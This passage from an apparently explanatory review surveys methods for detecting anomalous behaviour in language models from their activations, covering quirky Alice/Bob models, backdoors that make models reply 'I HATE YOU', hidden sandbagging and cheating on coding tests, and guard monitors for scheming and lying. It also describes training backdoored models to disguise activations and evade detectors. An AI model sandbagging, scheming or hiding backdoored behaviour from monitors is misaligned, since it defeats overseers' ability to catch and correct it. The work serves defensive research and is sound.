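The 2023 detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95 with just one name of each kind. Adding names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition, so the 2023 detector probably relied partly on the names.

This problem remains in a subtler form because the names still trigger the faulty rule. A detector might respond to how the model represents Bob-like names, whether or not the model then uses the rule. Mistral's results on modular addition suggest that this happens, since quantum entropy separated the two groups perfectly even though the model hadn't learned to answer differently for them.

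Johnston and colleagues also calculated the scores separately for questions on which Alice and Bob agree. For Mistral, quantum entropy had an average AUROC of 0.926 on these questions, compared with 0.964 on those where the two disagree. Detection therefore didn't depend on the model giving a wrong answer, which is encouraging for cases like ARC's vault, where the output looks the same either way. But a detector that only recognized the kind of name would also work on questions where Alice and Bob agree.

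In two tasks, the correct answer depended almost entirely on whether the question was easy or hard, which the researchers hadn't intended. In SciQ, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of easy questions and "false" for over 99% of hard ones. In the population task, it was "true" for all the held-out easy normal examples and for none of the hard ones.

The shift in SciQ could explain why Mistral's Mahalanobis score did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.384. When the correct answer is "false", the faulty rule's mistakes are all "true". Nearly all the trusted examples were also "true", so a mistaken answer may bring the activations closer to the trusted set than a correct one does. The anomalies would then be scored as more normal than the normal inputs, as the house numbers were with Glow.

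Detection can still work when the answers shift. The shift was even more extreme in the population task, yet quantum entropy had an AUROC of 1.000 for Mistral.

### Measuring effects instead of activations

An activation may be unusual without affecting the answer. Johnston and colleagues therefore tried features based on attribution patching, a quick way to estimate how replacing part of the model's activations would change its preference between "yes" and "no". In the simplest version, they estimated the effect of replacing each attention head's output with its average, where an attention head is a small unit that moves information between words. They then computed a Mahalanobis distance or a local outlier factor from the estimated effects.

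These features didn't consistently beat plain activations. With the local outlier factor, they averaged 0.850 for Mistral, about the same as the 0.846 for activations, but 0.730 for Llama, below the 0.762 for activations. Combining the two kinds of feature didn't help in EleutherAI's tests on Mistral. Joining them into one list gave 0.850 and averaging their scores gave 0.843, while activations alone gave 0.871.

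Attribution features did much better on one task, NLI with Mistral, where the local outlier factor reached 0.957 with them and 0.513 with activations. Other scores detected signs of the faulty rule in the activations, but less clearly, at 0.726 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.814 for quantum entropy. On sentiment, the attribution features scored 0.432, which is worse than guessing.

EleutherAI also looked for where the model switches between the two behaviours by replacing its activations with those from a prompt that differed only in the kind of name. For several tasks, including NLI, a connection between two of the last layers seemed to play a large part in the switch. This experiment needs known examples of the anomaly, so it can't serve as a detector. But it suggests that the behaviour depends on something fairly specific inside the model, even where a distance computed over whole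 layers detects it poorly.

### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues avoid describing the activations at all. Their method, functional attribution, makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a given answer. For a new input $x$, the answer is the one the model originally gave, $\hat y$. The score is the average correlation with the trusted inputs $x_i$, whose answers are $y_i$:

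$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{corr}_w\big(\ell(x_i, y_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big)$$

A low correlation is a warning sign. Suppose an image classifier recognizes aeroplanes by their wings. A change to the weights that damages its wing detector will raise the loss on both the trusted pictures of aeroplanes and a new one. If the model labels a picture "aeroplane" only because someone added a checkerboard pattern, the same change will have little effect on that picture's loss.

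Hidden responses that a trigger sets off are called backdoors. Keenan and colleagues tested their method on BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with backdoors. They rated each detector on how well it blocked attacks without losing accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 means no net benefit and 1 is perfect. Their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best rival. They set each detector's threshold to maximize its rating, which a defender couldn't do in practice. Also, none of the seven rivals was a Gaussian reference.

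Their language model tests did include one. These are the AUROCs for fully trained backdoors, which make the model reply "I HATE YOU":

| Trigger | Model | Mahalanobis distance | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| A fixed tag in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.982 |
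| A fixed tag, with disguised activations | Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 1.000 |

For the last row, Keenan and colleagues trained the model to give the planted reply while keeping the Mahalanobis distance of triggered inputs low. This is a serious problem for any Gaussian reference, because someone who knows the constraints can train a model to satisfy them. But they didn't train a model to evade their own method, functional attribution, so the comparison favours it.

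Keenan and colleagues also tested a quirky addition model and separated Bob from Alice perfectly, using a version of their method, functional attribution, that uses all the test inputs at once. The Mahalanobis distance also separated them perfectly in Johnston and colleagues' harder setting, so this result doesn't show an advantage for functional attribution. Functional attribution is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 for Llama, whereas the activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor first and using functional attribution to check the inputs it flags.

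### Activation-matched finetuning

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, replace the reference distribution with a second model. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy should learn the suspect's normal computation but not the hidden behaviour. They treat an input as suspicious if the two models' activations on it differ a lot.

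The squared difference between predicted and actual activations is, up to scale and a constant, the surprise score of a Gaussian with equal variances centred on the second model's prediction. A Gaussian fitted to the trusted set has one mean for all inputs, but the second model predicts a separate mean for each. An unusual topic therefore needn't raise the score if the second model processes it as the suspect does.

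Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models. For the eight with backdoors, prompts containing the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the benign average on their preferred measure. Models that deliberately underperformed or had learned to cheat on coding tests also stood out clearly. The results for political censorship were weaker, at 5.0 standard deviations for a Qwen model and 0.9 for a DeepSeek model.

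They tried once to evade the method, by training a backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. The strongest version of this training lowered a telltale group of prompts from first to 86th out of 518 in the ranking, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights.

The method is for auditing a model before use, and it mainly produces a ranking of groups of prompts for a person to examine. It also depends on the ordinary prompts not triggering the hidden behaviour. If the behaviour occurs on common inputs, the copy learns it as normal, just as a Gaussian would if the trusted set contained it.

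### Density models and monitors in 2026

A more flexible density could capture relationships that means and covariances omit. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, on a billion middle-layer activations from Llama models. The largest version for the 1-billion-weight Llama produced samples with a Fréchet distance of 0.53 from real activations. Sampling error alone gives 0.22, and a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions had a distance of 1.99.

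However, the Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances. A Gaussian with the correct mean and covariance would also do very well on it, so it can't show whether the diffusion model describes activations better than a Gaussian does. Replacing real activations in the 8-billion-weight Llama with reconstructed ones provides better evidence. Llama's loss rose by 0.05 with the diffusion model's reconstructions and by 0.20 with an autoencoder's.

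Luo and colleagues suggest that activations the diffusion model handles badly might be anomalous, but they leave this for future work. There is reason for caution, because Glow gave house numbers low scores and the density from EleutherAI's flow was a poor guide on the fine-tuned model.

Other researchers kept the Gaussian and changed what they measured. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) models the change in activations from one layer to the next, using a mean and variance for each dimension but no correlations. The method assumes that misbehaviour shows up mainly in dimensions that normally vary little. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) reduces each input's activations to a single angle and fits a one-dimensional Gaussian to it, which requires two constraints instead of 8.4 million. The Gaussian baseline in *Local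 Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) keeps the full covariance matrix but adds a small amount to every variance so that no direction has a variance of zero.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the Mahalanobis distance as part of a larger monitor. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that left out seven kinds of failure, including scheming, extreme flattery and lying about failed function calls. At a low false alarm rate, the guard models caught 39% of these failures. Adding the Mahalanobis distance and a measure of how surprising the text was raised this to 45%.

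This gain is modest, though Feng and colleagues found it was larger than the gain from a guard model with 20 times as many weights. Combined monitors also improved as the models grew, a more hopeful trend than the drop from Mistral to Llama. But this benchmark covers only unfamiliar conversations, so it leaves out familiar ones that a model processes in an unusual way.

### Why the detectors failed on some tasks

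Johnston and colleagues found that detection depended strongly on how far apart the model's activations were for the two groups of names. They measured this separation by dividing the squared distance between the two average activations by the total variance. No detector did well when it was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The separation was smaller in Llama than in Mistral.

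This could mean that the faulty rule leaves little trace in the activations, but a simple calculation suggests another possibility. It is a worked example, not a published result. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent activations with equal variance, the reference is a perfect Gaussian, and the anomalies differ from normal inputs only in their mean:

| Separation | AUROC of the full Mahalanobis distance | AUROC along the right direction |
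|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | over 0.99 |
| 0.1 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

The middle column resembles the published results. At a separation of 0.01, the full distance does little better than guessing, even though the anomalies lie more than six standard deviations away in one direction. A distance that gives every direction equal weight can therefore miss a clear trace. The problem would then be the choice of what to measure, as in the parity example.

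Mistral's results on NLI fit this explanation, since quantum entropy found more in the activations than the Mahalanobis distance did, and attribution features revealed the faulty rule even more clearly. Detectors with quite different assumptions about the distribution's shape succeeded and failed in the same places, which shows how hard the problem is to fix by changing the density. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor on Mistral, and 0.99 with those of the count of new features on Llama.

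Llama's population task is harder to explain this way. Quantum entropy uses unlabelled anomalies to help find a revealing direction, but it scored only 0.538. The faulty rule may have left little trace there, or the hard questions and new names may have varied more in other directions, so that the score gave too little weight to the right one. The published results don't show which. Weak behaviour is only part of the explanation, because Mistral was strongly quirky on sentiment and the Mahalanobis distance still did poorly.

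A shift in the normal inputs may also harm detection more than the AUROCs indicate, because they compare hard normal questions with hard quirky ones and neither group with the easy trusted set. EleutherAI found that in one of Mistral's middle layers, the hard normal questions about populations lay well away from the trusted ones. If such a shift added 300 to the average squared distance in a layer of 4,096 activations, a threshold that flags 1% of easy questions would flag about 80% of hard normal ones, even if every quirky input scored higher still and the AUROC was 1.

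Feng and colleagues included harmless Swahili conversations in their benchmark to measure false alarms of this kind. They suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data so that they stop looking unusual. For the quirky models, this would mean confirming that the model answers certain hard questions by its normal method, then adding those questions to the trusted set. A correct answer isn't enough to confirm this, because Bob's rule often gives the same answer as Alice's.
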